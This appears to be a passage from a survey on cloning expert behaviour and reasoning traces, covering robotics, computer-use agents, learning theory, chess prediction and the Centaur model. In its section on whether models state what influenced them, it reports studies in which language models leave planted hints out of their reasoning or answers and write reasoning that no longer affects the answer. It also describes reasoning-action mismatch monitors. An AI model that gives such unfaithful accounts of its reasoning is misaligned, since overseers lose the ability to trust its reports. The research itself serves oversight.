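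An early version of the agent had a form of compounding error in its thoughts. During training, the acting module had always received the correct thought from the log, so the agent had never practised recovering from a wrong one, just as an ordinary clone has never practised recovering from a wrong action. In one rollout, the agent formed a mistaken plan to pick up a blue box at step 53 and stuck to it until it ran out of time at step 2,880. Hu and Clune solved this by gradually replacing the logged thoughts with the network's own during training. When they switched all at once, the network generated nonsense such as "pickup door door".

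### Reasoning written after the event

Few people narrate their work, and those who do may leave out most of a practised skill. Many developers now ask a language model to add the missing reasoning to a log of human actions. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), an early example in robotics, trained a robot to describe its plan and the positions of objects and of its gripper before moving. Its performance rose substantially without any new demonstrations. *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (2026) used Google's Gemini 1.0 to write seven kinds of reasoning, including a plan, a list of visible objects and an explanation of the next movement.

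*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for office work and other everyday computer tasks. People worked on their own computers while a program recorded the screen, mouse and keyboard. The data set contains 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps each. Just before a click, the pointer is already over the right button, so a clone could learn to click wherever the pointer is, much as the brake light misled driving clones. To prevent this, the researchers paired each click with the screen as it looked before the mouse started to move.

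Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, then wrote the reasoning for each step. It first compared the screens before and after the action to judge whether the step was correct. It wrote the reasoning from the task, the earlier steps, the screen and the person's action, with a red marker where they had clicked. The training left out steps that Claude judged to be mistakes, but the reasoning for later steps could mention a mistake and how to correct it.

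Claude was therefore explaining an action it already knew. Suppose someone opens a menu because they have forgotten the keyboard shortcut. Claude might write that the menu is the most reliable way to find the command, which is a sensible reason but not the person's. The people Nisbett and Wilson studied often explained their own behaviour in this way, and Claude has even less access to the expert's thinking than they had to their own. Its text is only a reconstruction of the expert's reasoning, so a clone that reproduced it perfectly would not necessarily act for the expert's reasons.

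Training on reconstructed reasoning may still make the clone better at its task. Wang and colleagues report that training on screens and actions alone gave a success rate of 4.4 per cent on OSWorld, a set of 369 computer tasks. Their largest model, which was also trained on reasoning, reached 45.0 per cent on a corrected version of the tasks, but it had more data and many more parameters. In a closer comparison on one smaller model, replacing short reasoning with longer reasoning that reviewed earlier steps raised success from 11.5 to 15.3 per cent.

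They also varied what a trained model wrote before acting. It completed 16.9 per cent of tasks when it stated only its action, 18.5 per cent when it wrote a thought first, and 17.6 per cent when it also described the screen. Writing a thought therefore gained about six tasks out of 369, and results on this test vary between runs. The training data made a larger difference. A model trained only on examples with a thought and an action completed 13.1 per cent of tasks, compared with 18.5 per cent for the model trained on a mixture of all three formats.

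### Whether the clone has to use its reasoning

Writing out reasons takes time, which matters when the machine is moving. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model from NVIDIA that writes a "chain of causation" before it predicts the car's path. At a four-way stop, it can write that other vehicles entered the intersection first, then give way to them. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that one part of the model learns to predict the written reasons, while another part reads the first part's internal state and learns to turn random noise into a course for the car.

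In *TacitVLA*, Lu, You and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network needs to read its written reasoning to choose actions. They trained three versions of the same networks on the same robot and driving data. The first was trained without reasoning. The second learned to write reasoning, and the part that chose actions could read what the network had just written. The third also learned to write reasoning, but its action part could not read what the network was currently writing.

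| Test | No reasoning | Action part reads current text | Action part cannot read current text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tasks under altered conditions | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.9% |
| Simulated driving, overall score | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% |
| Robot tasks that involve counting | 79.0% | 86.7% | 89.5% |
| Pressing a button the right number of times | 7.7% | 73.3% | 74.3% |

Learning to write the reasoning produced nearly all the benefit, apparently by giving the network a better internal description of the scene. During a rollout, the network writes the text from the same observation it uses to act, so the text gives the action part extra computation but no new information. Skipping the text cut the time the robot needed to choose its next movements from 495 milliseconds to 147.

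The last two tests are different because the camera image doesn't show how many times the robot has already pressed the button. Both reasoning versions kept a written list of completed steps. The action part could read every entry except the newest, which the network wrote while the robot was moving. The version without reasoning had no list, so these two tests measure the combined value of memory and reasoning. Reasoning did not help with the simpler robot tasks under normal conditions, where all three versions completed about 98 per cent.

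Earlier work on robots had similar results. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) reports that robots trained with reasoning but run without it kept much of the improvement and were about three times as fast. Writing out the reasoning still worked best on real robots. Adding meaningless tokens, which give a network extra computation but no content, did not help.

These results seem to conflict with procedure cloning, where learning to predict the search steps as a side task was not enough in large mazes. This may be because the tasks differ. Finding a route through a large maze takes a long series of steps, each of which needs the result of the last, while a robot reaching for a bowl may mainly need to recognise what is in front of it. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) found a similar difference between tasks on a real robot that alternates between written reasoning and predicted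 images. With only one of the two, the robot matched the full method's 90 per cent success rate at hanging up a cup, but scored 25 to 40 points lower on long tasks.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Without Inference Cost*, use written reasoning to train a robot that never writes any itself. They recorded people adjusting the position of a bottle 500 times, and Gemini wrote explanations of the physical causes of each movement. During training, an extra loss term pulled the network's internal representation of each action towards a numerical encoding of the explanation. They then discarded the explanations and trained the network on a small amount of robot data.

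The robot succeeded in 79 of 100 attempts when it trained on the human recordings alone. This rose to 85 when each recording had one explanation, and to 90 when each phase of the movement had its own. With 100 attempts per training method, gaps of five or six points could be due to chance. Giving the network the explanations as input reduced success to 71.

Li and colleagues also replaced the explanations with a plain instruction, and success fell to 58. They conclude that the content of the text matters. But the instruction barely changes from one recording to the next, so it pulls all the actions towards the same encoding, which could lower success whatever its content. Explanations taken from the wrong recordings would have been a better control because they vary as much as the right ones.

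### Training on the wrong reasoning

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of control on mazes in *Beyond Semantics*. Their expert used A*, a search method that always explores the cell with the lowest total of moves so far plus estimated distance left. The trace lists each cell when the search finds it and again when it finishes with it. Because the rules of A* are exact, a program can check every line of a trace.

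The researchers trained language models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. They trained some models on only the mazes and their solutions, and others on the correct traces as well. For a third group, they shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with its own solution but another maze's trace.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Solutions only | Correct traces | Shuffled traces |
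|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops | Same kind | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Mazes without loops | Long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Mazes without loops | Open caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Same kind | Not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Open caves | Not reported | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given. They still did far better than models trained on solutions alone, and in most tests better than models trained on correct traces.

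Shuffling a small share of the traces made them wrong and lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the share approached 100 per cent. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that traces need to be consistent rather than correct. A model can learn to ignore what the traces say if all of them are irrelevant, but it cannot tell when to rely on them if only some are.

Even models trained on correct traces sometimes reached the right answer through an invalid search. In a separate experiment on mazes that required longer searches than any in training, only 52 per cent of the correct solutions followed a valid trace. Some of the invalid traces may have been nearly right, since one illegal step makes a whole trace invalid. Further training that rewarded correct solutions made the models more accurate but did not reliably make their traces more valid. For the model trained on mazes without loops, accuracy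 on mazes of the same kind rose from 79.9 to 89.6 per cent, and the share of correct solutions with a valid trace rose from 97.1 to 98.2 per cent. For the model trained on randomly placed walls, accuracy rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but that share fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent.

An irrelevant trace might help in at least two ways. Writing it gives the model more computation before it has to answer, and the model may use this for something other than what the text describes. Learning to predict searches of other mazes may also teach the model something about mazes in general. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but meaningless tokens did not help in the robot experiments, which suggests that extra computation is not always enough. Neither explanation requires the trace to describe how the model found its answer.

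Valmeekam and colleagues' results do not undermine procedure cloning. A procedure-cloning network reads its move from the last snapshot, so shuffled snapshots would give it the wrong moves. Their models can look back at the maze while writing the solution, so they can bypass the trace. The researchers accept that a trace can have meaning, but argue that a correct answer is not evidence that it does.

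### Whether models state what influenced them

Nobody can check ordinary written reasoning line by line the way Valmeekam's program checked A*, so researchers test whether the reasoning mentions a hint they have planted. They ask a language model a question, then repeat it with a hint towards one answer, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and its reasoning should mention the hint.

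In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning acknowledged hints that had influenced their answers. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 frequently left out these influences, and acknowledged some kinds of hint only 25 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also wrote the reasoning for OpenCUA, where it explained other people's actions instead of its own answers.

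Newer models can disclose much more in their reasoning than in the answers users see. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93 per cent of its reasoning traces but in none of its final answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8 and 5.3 per cent. Such figures depend on who or what decides whether a trace acknowledges the hint. Across all the models in the study, the rate was 69.7 per cent according to one automatic judge and 82.6 per cent according to another.

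A model that mentions the hint may still be wrong about how much the hint affected its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* also describes a 2026 study that examined models' internal activity while they reasoned. Some models settled on an answer early, then kept writing reasoning that no longer affected it.

An engineer can at least compare a clone's reasoning with the action that follows. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) provides 150 pairs of written reasoning and driving paths from Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model, for testing monitors that look for mismatches. A mismatch is a sign that something has gone wrong, but finding none is only weak evidence that the reasoning produced the action. The action part of one version of Lu's driving model cannot read the text, so that version could write that it is braking for a pedestrian and then brake, even though the text did not affect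 the braking.

Changing the reasoning and watching what the clone does is a stronger test. Thought Cloning passes it, because the agent did better when Hu and Clune gave it the solver's thoughts. The agent also nearly always announced actions such as picking up an object before taking them. Hu and Clune used this to stop the agent whenever its thoughts mentioned a forbidden action, such as touching a red item, which prevented almost all such actions in three tests. This kind of safeguard requires the thoughts to predict the agent's next action, but not to give the real reason for it.

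## How many examples a record of the reasoning saves

Procedure cloning, which records each step of a search, achieved complete success in large mazes where imitation without that record had failed completely. Learning theorists have since worked out how many examples such a record can save, but their assumptions fit better when the expert is a search program than when it is a person.

### One rule applied many times

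Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, set up the comparison that later work builds on. An expert answers a question *x* by applying one unknown rule *f* again and again. Each time, the rule reads everything written so far and adds a symbol:

z₁ = f(x),  z₂ = f(x z₁),  …,  z_T = f(x z₁ … z_{T−1}).

The last symbol is the answer. In the simplest case every symbol is 0 or 1, so the answer is yes or no. T is the number of reasoning steps behind one answer, whereas the horizon is the number of decisions in a run. A language model fits this setup because it uses the same weights for every word it writes.

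One learner sees only questions and final answers, while the other also sees every step in between. Both know which class of rules *f* belongs to, and both are graded only on their final answers to new questions of the same kind.

The number of examples a learner needs depends on how varied the candidate rules are. This variety is usually measured by the VC dimension, *d*, which is the largest number of questions for which the candidates can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. Learning a single step to an error rate of ε takes on the order of (*d* + log(1/δ))/ε examples, where δ is the chance of failing because of an unlucky sample.

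Joshi and colleagues proved that, for reasoning with T steps, the number of examples needed grows no faster than d·log T with full traces and d·T with answers only. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) then showed in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that with full traces the number need not depend on T. With answers only, it can grow at nearly any rate from constant to linear in T, depending on the class of rules.

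The linear case comes from rules that each follow a secret list of 0s and 1s. A rule writes the next entry if the string so far matches the beginning of its list, and otherwise writes 0. The VC dimension of a single step is only 1, because if a rule writes 1 after some string, its list must start with that string, and this fixes what the rule writes after any shorter beginning of that string.

Suppose the list starts with T zeros, and coin tosses decide the next T entries. Each question is a string of between 1 and T zeros, all equally likely. Starting from *j* zeros, T steps lead to entry j + T, so each question has its own answer, and an answer reveals nothing about the others. A full trace from *j* zeros shows all the entries up to j + T, which include the answers to every shorter question. The learner then lacks only the answers to questions longer than any it has seen. If it guesses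 whatever it does not know, an average error of 5 per cent takes this many examples:

| Steps per answer (T) | Answers only | Full traces |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 6 |
| 1,000 | About 2,300 | 9 |

With answers only, the number of examples needed rises from tens to thousands, while with full traces it stays below ten. These are only orders of magnitude, since other rules would give different figures.

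Hanneke and colleagues got slower growth by letting fewer entries vary. In one version, the VC dimension of the answers for T steps is √T, rounded up, so it is 4 for 10 steps and 32 for 1,000. They also proved that no single measure of a class can both identify every case of slower-than-linear growth and put a useful limit on it, so an engineer has no general test for how much a record of the steps would save.

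Their bound for full traces contains a factor that can be exponential in *d*. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) removes this factor. For yes-or-no symbols, learning the whole trace takes about as many examples as learning one step, even if a single wrong symbol counts as failure. Li's method is impractical because for each new question it has to compare all the traces that the candidate rules could produce.

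Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reach the same rate with a simple method. They train several models on random resamples of the traces and let them vote on each symbol. If δ is 5 per cent, the method needs 9 models for 10 steps and 16 for 1,000. The vote matters because a single model, which is what ordinary training produces, can need a number of examples that grows with log T even when it fits every trace.

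The gap between the two learners is limited if the class contains only N rules. Each rule gives one answer to each question however many times it is applied, so about log(N/δ)/ε examples are enough for both learners, whatever T is. Linear threshold rules, for example, output 1 if a weighted sum of the last *d* symbols is large enough. There are at most about 2^(d²) of them, up to a constant in the exponent, so a learner that sees only answers needs at most on the order of d² examples.

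*On the VC Dimension of Autoregressive Linear Threshold Functions* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) proves that learning from answers alone requires on the order of *d*² examples once *T* reaches *d*², while learning from full traces requires on the order of *d*. The proof encodes a row of yes-or-no labels in the binary digits of a single weight, and the repeated steps read out the digits one at a time. It guarantees a VC dimension of at least *d*²/3024², which exceeds *d* only when *d* is above about nine million. The proof therefore shows how the gap grows, but not how large it is for a rule of ordinary size.

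### Finding the rule in reasonable time

A learner with enough examples still has to find a rule that fits them. For linear threshold rules, full traces make this easy. Each recorded step shows whether the weighted sum of the symbols before it reached the threshold, which gives one inequality. Linear programming, a standard method for solving many such inequalities together, finds suitable weights in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. With answers only, the learner does not know the intermediate symbols, which depend on the weights it is trying to find.

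Joshi and colleagues proved that, under one assumption, no polynomial-time method can learn these rules from answers, even to a fixed error rate just below 50 per cent. The assumption is that, for some fixed number of layers, no polynomial-time method can learn threshold circuits from examples. These circuits are networks of units that each compare a weighted sum with a threshold. Repeating one threshold rule can imitate any of these circuits, so a fast way to learn these rules from answers would also be a fast way to learn the circuits.

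Nobody has proved the assumption, but it follows from several widely held beliefs in cryptography, including that RSA encryption is hard to invert. It would also follow if it is hard to prove that certain random logic formulas have no solution. These formulas are in the same family as 3-SAT, a standard problem about whether a logic formula can be true. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) describes the machine-checked proof. Anthropic (2026) published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The exponent in a 2^o(n) running time grows more slowly than the number of variables *n*. The running time can still grow faster than every polynomial, and the assumption excludes only polynomial-time learning, so a 2^o(n) algorithm does not refute it.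 The refutation is still a reason for caution about other beliefs that rest mainly on nobody having found a fast method.

### How much the steps give away

Some traces reveal far more about a rule than others of the same length. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure this by asking how quickly the traces expose a wrong rule. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace. For the true rule h* and a wrong rule *h*, let

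I(h*, h) = −log Pr[ h* and h give the same steps and the same answer ],

where the probability is over the questions. The CoT information at error level ε is the smallest value of I among all the candidates that answer more than a share ε of the questions wrongly. A wrong rule matches *m* examples by luck with probability e^(−m·I). With N candidates, log(N/δ)/I examples are therefore enough to eliminate every rule that is wrong too often, by the same argument that Foster and colleagues used for clones.

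Suppose there are a million candidate rules, δ is 5 per cent, and the engineer wants to eliminate every rule that gives more than 1 per cent wrong answers. With answers alone, I can be as low as −log 0.99, or about 0.01, and the formula gives about 1,670 examples. If the examples also record the steps, and each of those rules differs from the true one in its steps or its answer on at least half of the questions, I is at least 0.69 and 25 examples are enough.

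The steps add nothing if any way of producing them can be paired with any way of producing answers. For example, a pilot might read out her altitude before every action. Her words would be the same under every hypothesis about how she uses the controls, so they would not help the learner choose between hypotheses. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives a construction in which every step repeats the final answer, so the full trace contains no more information than the answer alone. At the other extreme, a trace that spelled out the whole rule would let the learner finish after one example.

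### Making up for missing steps with more answers

So far the rule has always given the same next step in the same situation, but people and language models can take different steps. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) studies a rule that gives only the probability that the next symbol is 1. The learner has to estimate the probability that the final symbol is 1. A full trace then shows only one of the lines of reasoning the expert could have followed.

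Doron-Arad and colleagues measure error by the KL divergence and prove a limit on how much worse answers can be than traces:

n_answers(ε) ≤ (40T/ε)·(1 + n_traces(ε/24)).

Here n_answers(ε) and n_traces(ε) are the numbers of examples that each learner needs to reach error ε with probability at least two-thirds, for the hardest rule in the class. If ε is 0.05, the factor 40T/ε is 8,000 for 10 steps and 800,000 for 1,000 steps. The limit is loose, but for some classes the number of answers must grow in proportion to T/ε.

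The proof shows how answers can replace traces. The learner takes some questions and writes down every possible set of traces for them. It runs the trace-based method on each set, one of which must be what the expert wrote. It then uses further answers to combine the resulting predictions, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. This removes the need to record steps, but it would take an impossible amount of computing. Ten questions with ten steps each give 2¹⁰⁰ sets, or about 10³⁰.

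The limit applies when learning from traces must reach an accuracy 24 times finer than learning from answers alone. When both must reach the same accuracy, no general limit exists. For any chosen multiple, Doron-Arad and colleagues can construct a class in which learning from answers alone needs more than that many times the examples needed with traces. They design these classes around the requested accuracy, so ordinary tasks need not behave this way.

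In a more natural class, the probability of each symbol depends on a weighted sum of the last *d* symbols, as in a very simple language model. With *d*² steps, learning from full traces takes roughly *d*/ε examples, while learning from answers alone takes roughly *d*²/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. A polynomial-time method can learn from the traces, but none can learn from the answers alone if learning parity with noise is hard. That problem is to work out which bits of a string are being added up, given only reports of whether the total is odd or even, some of them wrong.

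### When the expert is a person

All the guarantees for full traces require that the trace is complete, that it contains the steps that led to the answer, and that the learner can represent the rule that produced it. The breadth-first search in procedure cloning nearly meets these conditions, because it repeats one operation and a program can save every snapshot. A record of a person thinking aloud does not meet them, because practised people stop noticing many of their steps and cannot report them.

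If steps are missing, the number of examples needed may depend on T again. Suppose a record keeps every tenth step of 1,000. If each recorded step contains everything that later steps need, the learner sees only the result of each ten-step stretch, which is roughly the answers-only problem for T = 10. If later steps depend on something unrecorded, the problem can't be divided this way. Missing steps also prevent linear programming from being used directly, because it requires both the input and the output of each step.

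Explanations written after the expert has acted cause a different problem. Suppose a language model sees a situation and the expert's action, and always gives the same explanation for the same pair. Any two rules that choose the same action in a situation then get the same explanation, so the explanations cannot distinguish between rules that the actions do not already distinguish, and by Altabaa's measure they add nothing. An explanation may also depend on the action from its first word. The clone then has to work out the action before it can start writing, so the hard part of the problem gets no easier. If such explanations still improve a clone, as they seem to have done for computer tasks, the benefit must come from something else, such as general knowledge that the language model adds.

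A trace from a process other than the expert's can be useful if that process is complete and reaches the right answers. The bounds then apply to that process, so the clone may succeed at the task, but it learns that process's steps instead of the expert's. If no candidate rule could have produced the traces, fitting them may give no guarantee. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty describe a case in which some candidate gets every answer right but every candidate gets every trace wrong. A learner that counts an example as correct only when both trace and answer match cannot tell the candidates apart, and would do better to ignore the traces. Traces can still help in practice without a guarantee, since Valmeekam's models learned more from shuffled traces than from solutions alone.

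Even correct traces can be hard to learn from if they come from several people. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) studies two sources that always reach the same answer by different steps. Each question comes with a trace from only one source, and the learner knows which. Either source alone would be easy to learn from, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no polynomial-time method can learn to answer new questions from the combined data, even with a fixed error rate just below 50 per cent. A model trained on one source's traces is reliable only for the kind of question that source handled, and the learner may have no practical way to tell which kind of question a new one is.

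The learner can still train one model per source and offer both answers, one of which will usually be right. It can also avoid the problem by choosing, as it learns, which source to ask about each question. The number of traces it needs from each source then does not depend on its target error rate. An engineer with two pilots may therefore gain more by deciding which landings each pilot should talk through than by pooling existing commentaries.

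## Whether the same behaviour means the same reasoning or goals

Joshi and colleagues' two sources always gave the same answers but reached them by different steps, so nobody who saw only the answers could have told them apart. Any copy of an expert raises the same difficulty. The pole-balancing clone moved differently from the student it copied, so an observer could tell them apart. If a clone matched the student perfectly, we still wouldn't know how it chose its actions or what it would do if the task changed.

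### Different processes, identical behaviour

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation on any subject without thinking. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Programmers store every conversation in which one side's replies make sense, perhaps by working out what a particular person would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It repeats this after each reply, matching the whole conversation so far. The machine's answers are all sensible, but Block argues that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand.

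Block also imagines a man called Jones who plays two grandmasters at once by repeating each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves are as good as theirs but are no evidence that he can play chess. Block claims only that some ways of producing intelligent behaviour involve no intelligence. He would still count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours.

Nobody could build the conversation machine, because it would have to store replies to too many conversations. Ten remarks, each chosen from a million sentences, give 10⁶⁰ possible sequences, while the Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms. A blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), maintains that no memorising machine can pass such a test. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects instead that the machine's use of language, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.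 The objection about size matters most for clones, because a clone that acts well in far more situations than it could store must be using a more general method, though its success doesn't show which one.

*The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (Anderson, 1978) gives a proof that applies to more realistic processes. Psychologists were arguing about whether people store what they imagine as something like a picture or as abstract statements. Anderson divides any such theory into three operations: E turns a stimulus S into an internal representation, T transforms that representation, and D turns the result into a response. The response is D(T(E(S))).

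Now take any translation *f* from pictures to statements that loses no distinctions and that a computer could also run backwards, as f⁻¹. A rival theory can use statements throughout, with the operations

E* = f∘E,  T* = f∘T∘f⁻¹,  D* = D∘f⁻¹,

where ∘ means that the operation on the right comes first. Each f⁻¹ undoes the *f* before it, so D*(T*(E*(S))) = D(T(E(S))) for every stimulus. The two theories predict the same responses, and no experiment on responses alone can separate them.

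In Anderson's example, people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. On the picture theory, the mind holds a grid of filled and empty squares and turns it a little at a time until the letter is upright. On the other theory, the mind holds a list of the letter's lines and their angles to an axis, and could change the angle of the axis a little at a time. Both theories predict slower answers for letters with more tilt, because they need more steps. The general proof also covers reaction times, provided that the rival process can do its extra translating fast enough.

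Hayes-Roth (1978) replied in *Distinguishing theories of representation* that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions, and listed five fallacies, including the claim that behaviour cannot distinguish alternative models. Anderson answered in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). The theorem does not rule out using evidence to choose between theories, because it compares a theory with a rival built to match it. Anderson thought that simplicity and efficiency could narrow the choice, and that physiological data might settle it.

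Engineers who want to know how a pilot decides when to flare can rule out many processes, but they can never narrow the possibilities to one. If she responds within a fifth of a second, she has no time for a long calculation. If people can keep only about four items in mind, as Ericsson and Simon suggest, she isn't comparing twenty readings at once. Engineers can learn more by changing what she sees. A pilot who judges height by the apparent width of the runway should flare too low over an unusually narrow one, while a pilot who relies on an accurate altimeter should not. That mistake would be good evidence that she uses the runway's width, because a process that doesn't use it would be unlikely to produce the same error.

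With a clone, an engineer can also change the internal representation. Changing one square of a stored grid would generally have a different effect from changing one statement in a list, even if the two systems had always behaved alike. Goals are harder to identify than representations. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a pilot who wants to crash but always lands safely, and who would therefore pass every test of timing, errors and changed runways.

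### Predicting chess players

Online chess provides enough data to test how closely a model can match people's actions. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, 2020) trained nine networks called Maia on games from Lichess, one for each band of 100 rating points from 1100 to 1900. Each network learned from 12 million games to predict the next move. The researchers tested them on about 500,000 positions per band, leaving out opening moves, which players often know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds left.

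Two chess engines built to win, Stockfish and Leela, matched people's moves less often than the Maia networks did. Stockfish, which searches through possible continuations, matched 33 to 41 per cent of moves, and Leela, which learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46 per cent. Each Maia network matched between 50.8 and 52.9 per cent in the rating band it predicted best, which was usually close to the one it had trained on. Limiting how far ahead Stockfish searched made it a weaker player but didn't make it predict weak players better than strong ones. An engine can therefore win about as often as a person of a given strength while choosing different moves.

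*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier models on 884,049 positions from 2022. Maia-3 had trained on games from 2023 to 2025.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Explicit search | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 92 | No | 51.6% |
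| Maia-2 | 23 | No | 52.0% |
| Allie | 355 | No | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 | No | 57.1% |

Allie and Maia-3 also received the preceding moves as input, which the two older models did not in this comparison. No model could reach 100 per cent, because players of the same rating choose different moves in the same position.

Chess players think ahead at least some of the time, yet the best predictor of their moves runs no search. Adding search raised Allie's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and lowered the original Maia's by 5 to 10. The search methods probably examined different continuations from the ones people consider, while a network can learn which moves usually result from people's thinking without repeating that thinking. The drop in Maia's accuracy is therefore not good evidence that people don't look ahead, because a model's accuracy is not a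 guide to how people choose their moves.

Models can also copy one person instead of a whole rating band. According to *Matilda* (2026), further training on a single player's games raised Maia's accuracy for that player by 4 to 5 percentage points, but required at least 5,000 games. A later method needs only about 20. But a copy can still miss habits that people share. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) tested Maia for known human biases while Maia and Leela shared the choice of moves, which could lead to positions unlike those in Maia's training. Maia showed most of these biases, but it did not avoid backward moves any more than Leela did, although people tend to prefer advancing.

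### Predicting people in experiments

*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) is a more ambitious attempt to predict people. The researchers described 160 psychology experiments in ordinary language, along with more than 10 million choices made by 60,092 participants. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict those choices, adding new weights equal to 0.15 per cent of the model's size. The loss counted only the participants' responses, so this was behavioural cloning of all the participants at once.

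The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing, and also tested Centaur on experiments outside the training data. The figures below are the average negative log-probability of the choices people made, so lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
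| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A model would score about 0.44 if it gave every choice people actually made a probability of 64 per cent. The equivalent probability for the specialised models is 57 per cent. Centaur's uncertainty also helped predict how long people took to respond, since people tend to be slower when a choice is less predictable.

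Most of these tests give Centaur the participant's real earlier choices, so they measure action agreement. Binz and colleagues also ran rollouts, in which Centaur continued from its own choices. In a two-option gambling task, it scored about as well as people and explored in a similar way. In another task, it showed the same mixture of planning and simple trial and error as people. However, Musslick (2025) found that although Centaur predicted people well, its behaviour diverged from human data when it generated its own responses.

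Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the description of the task. They took the four tasks on which it predicted people best and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always output the letter J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. When given only the participant's sequence of choices, it beat them on two. People's choices follow patterns, such as repeating the last one, so Centaur could be using the same kind of shortcut as the copycat driving clones. It did predict better with the original text, so it must also use some information besides the previous choices.

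The instruction to output J is a less convincing test. The text that followed it still recorded the choices of real participants, who had never received that instruction. A good predictor of the record should therefore ignore it, although a good imitation of a person in the experiment should probably obey it. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) makes the related point that Centaur performs the same task in all 160 experiments. It reads the start of a story about a participant and predicts how the story continues, rather than taking part in the experiment itself.

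Other critics object to treating prediction as explanation. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) sees Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing people's behaviour indicates that a model shares their mental mechanisms. *Centaur: A model without a theory* accepts that Centaur beat existing models in 159 of the 160 experiments but argues that it is not bound by the basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly when experimenters change a task. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested its short-term memory and reaction times, and the University of Bristol reports that both differed considerably from people's. O'Grady (2025), in a news article for *Science*, describes critics' complaints that it could recall too many digits and respond at superhuman speed. Such evidence can narrow the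 choice of processes, and here it counts against a close match with people.

Binz and colleagues' preprint presented Centaur as a unified model of human cognition, but according to Pirolli they toned down this claim before *Nature* published the work. Live Science asked them about Liu and Ding's results but had received no reply by publication. Their most substantial answer is in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), which also uses Centaur to improve a simple, readable model. In a task where people compared products using experts' ratings, they looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the simple model did not. In the simple model, people switched between counting the positive ratings and following the most reliable expert. The choices it missed suggested that people blend the two rules, and a model with a weighted average predicted about as well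 as Centaur. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes this as a path to better explanations. Centaur shows how much of people's behaviour a model could predict, but researchers still have to supply and test the explanation.

### What training on behaviour builds inside a network

A network trained only on actions can still develop complex internal structure. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for signs of planning in the network used by the chess program Leela. The network had learned to predict which moves Leela's search program would favour, so it was in effect a clone of that program. They ran it without the search and replaced parts of its internal state with values from a slightly different position. In positions where the best line of play was clear, its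 choice depended heavily on the information it stored about the square of a move it would make later. A simple classifier that read the internal state could identify the best move two turns ahead 92 per cent of the time.
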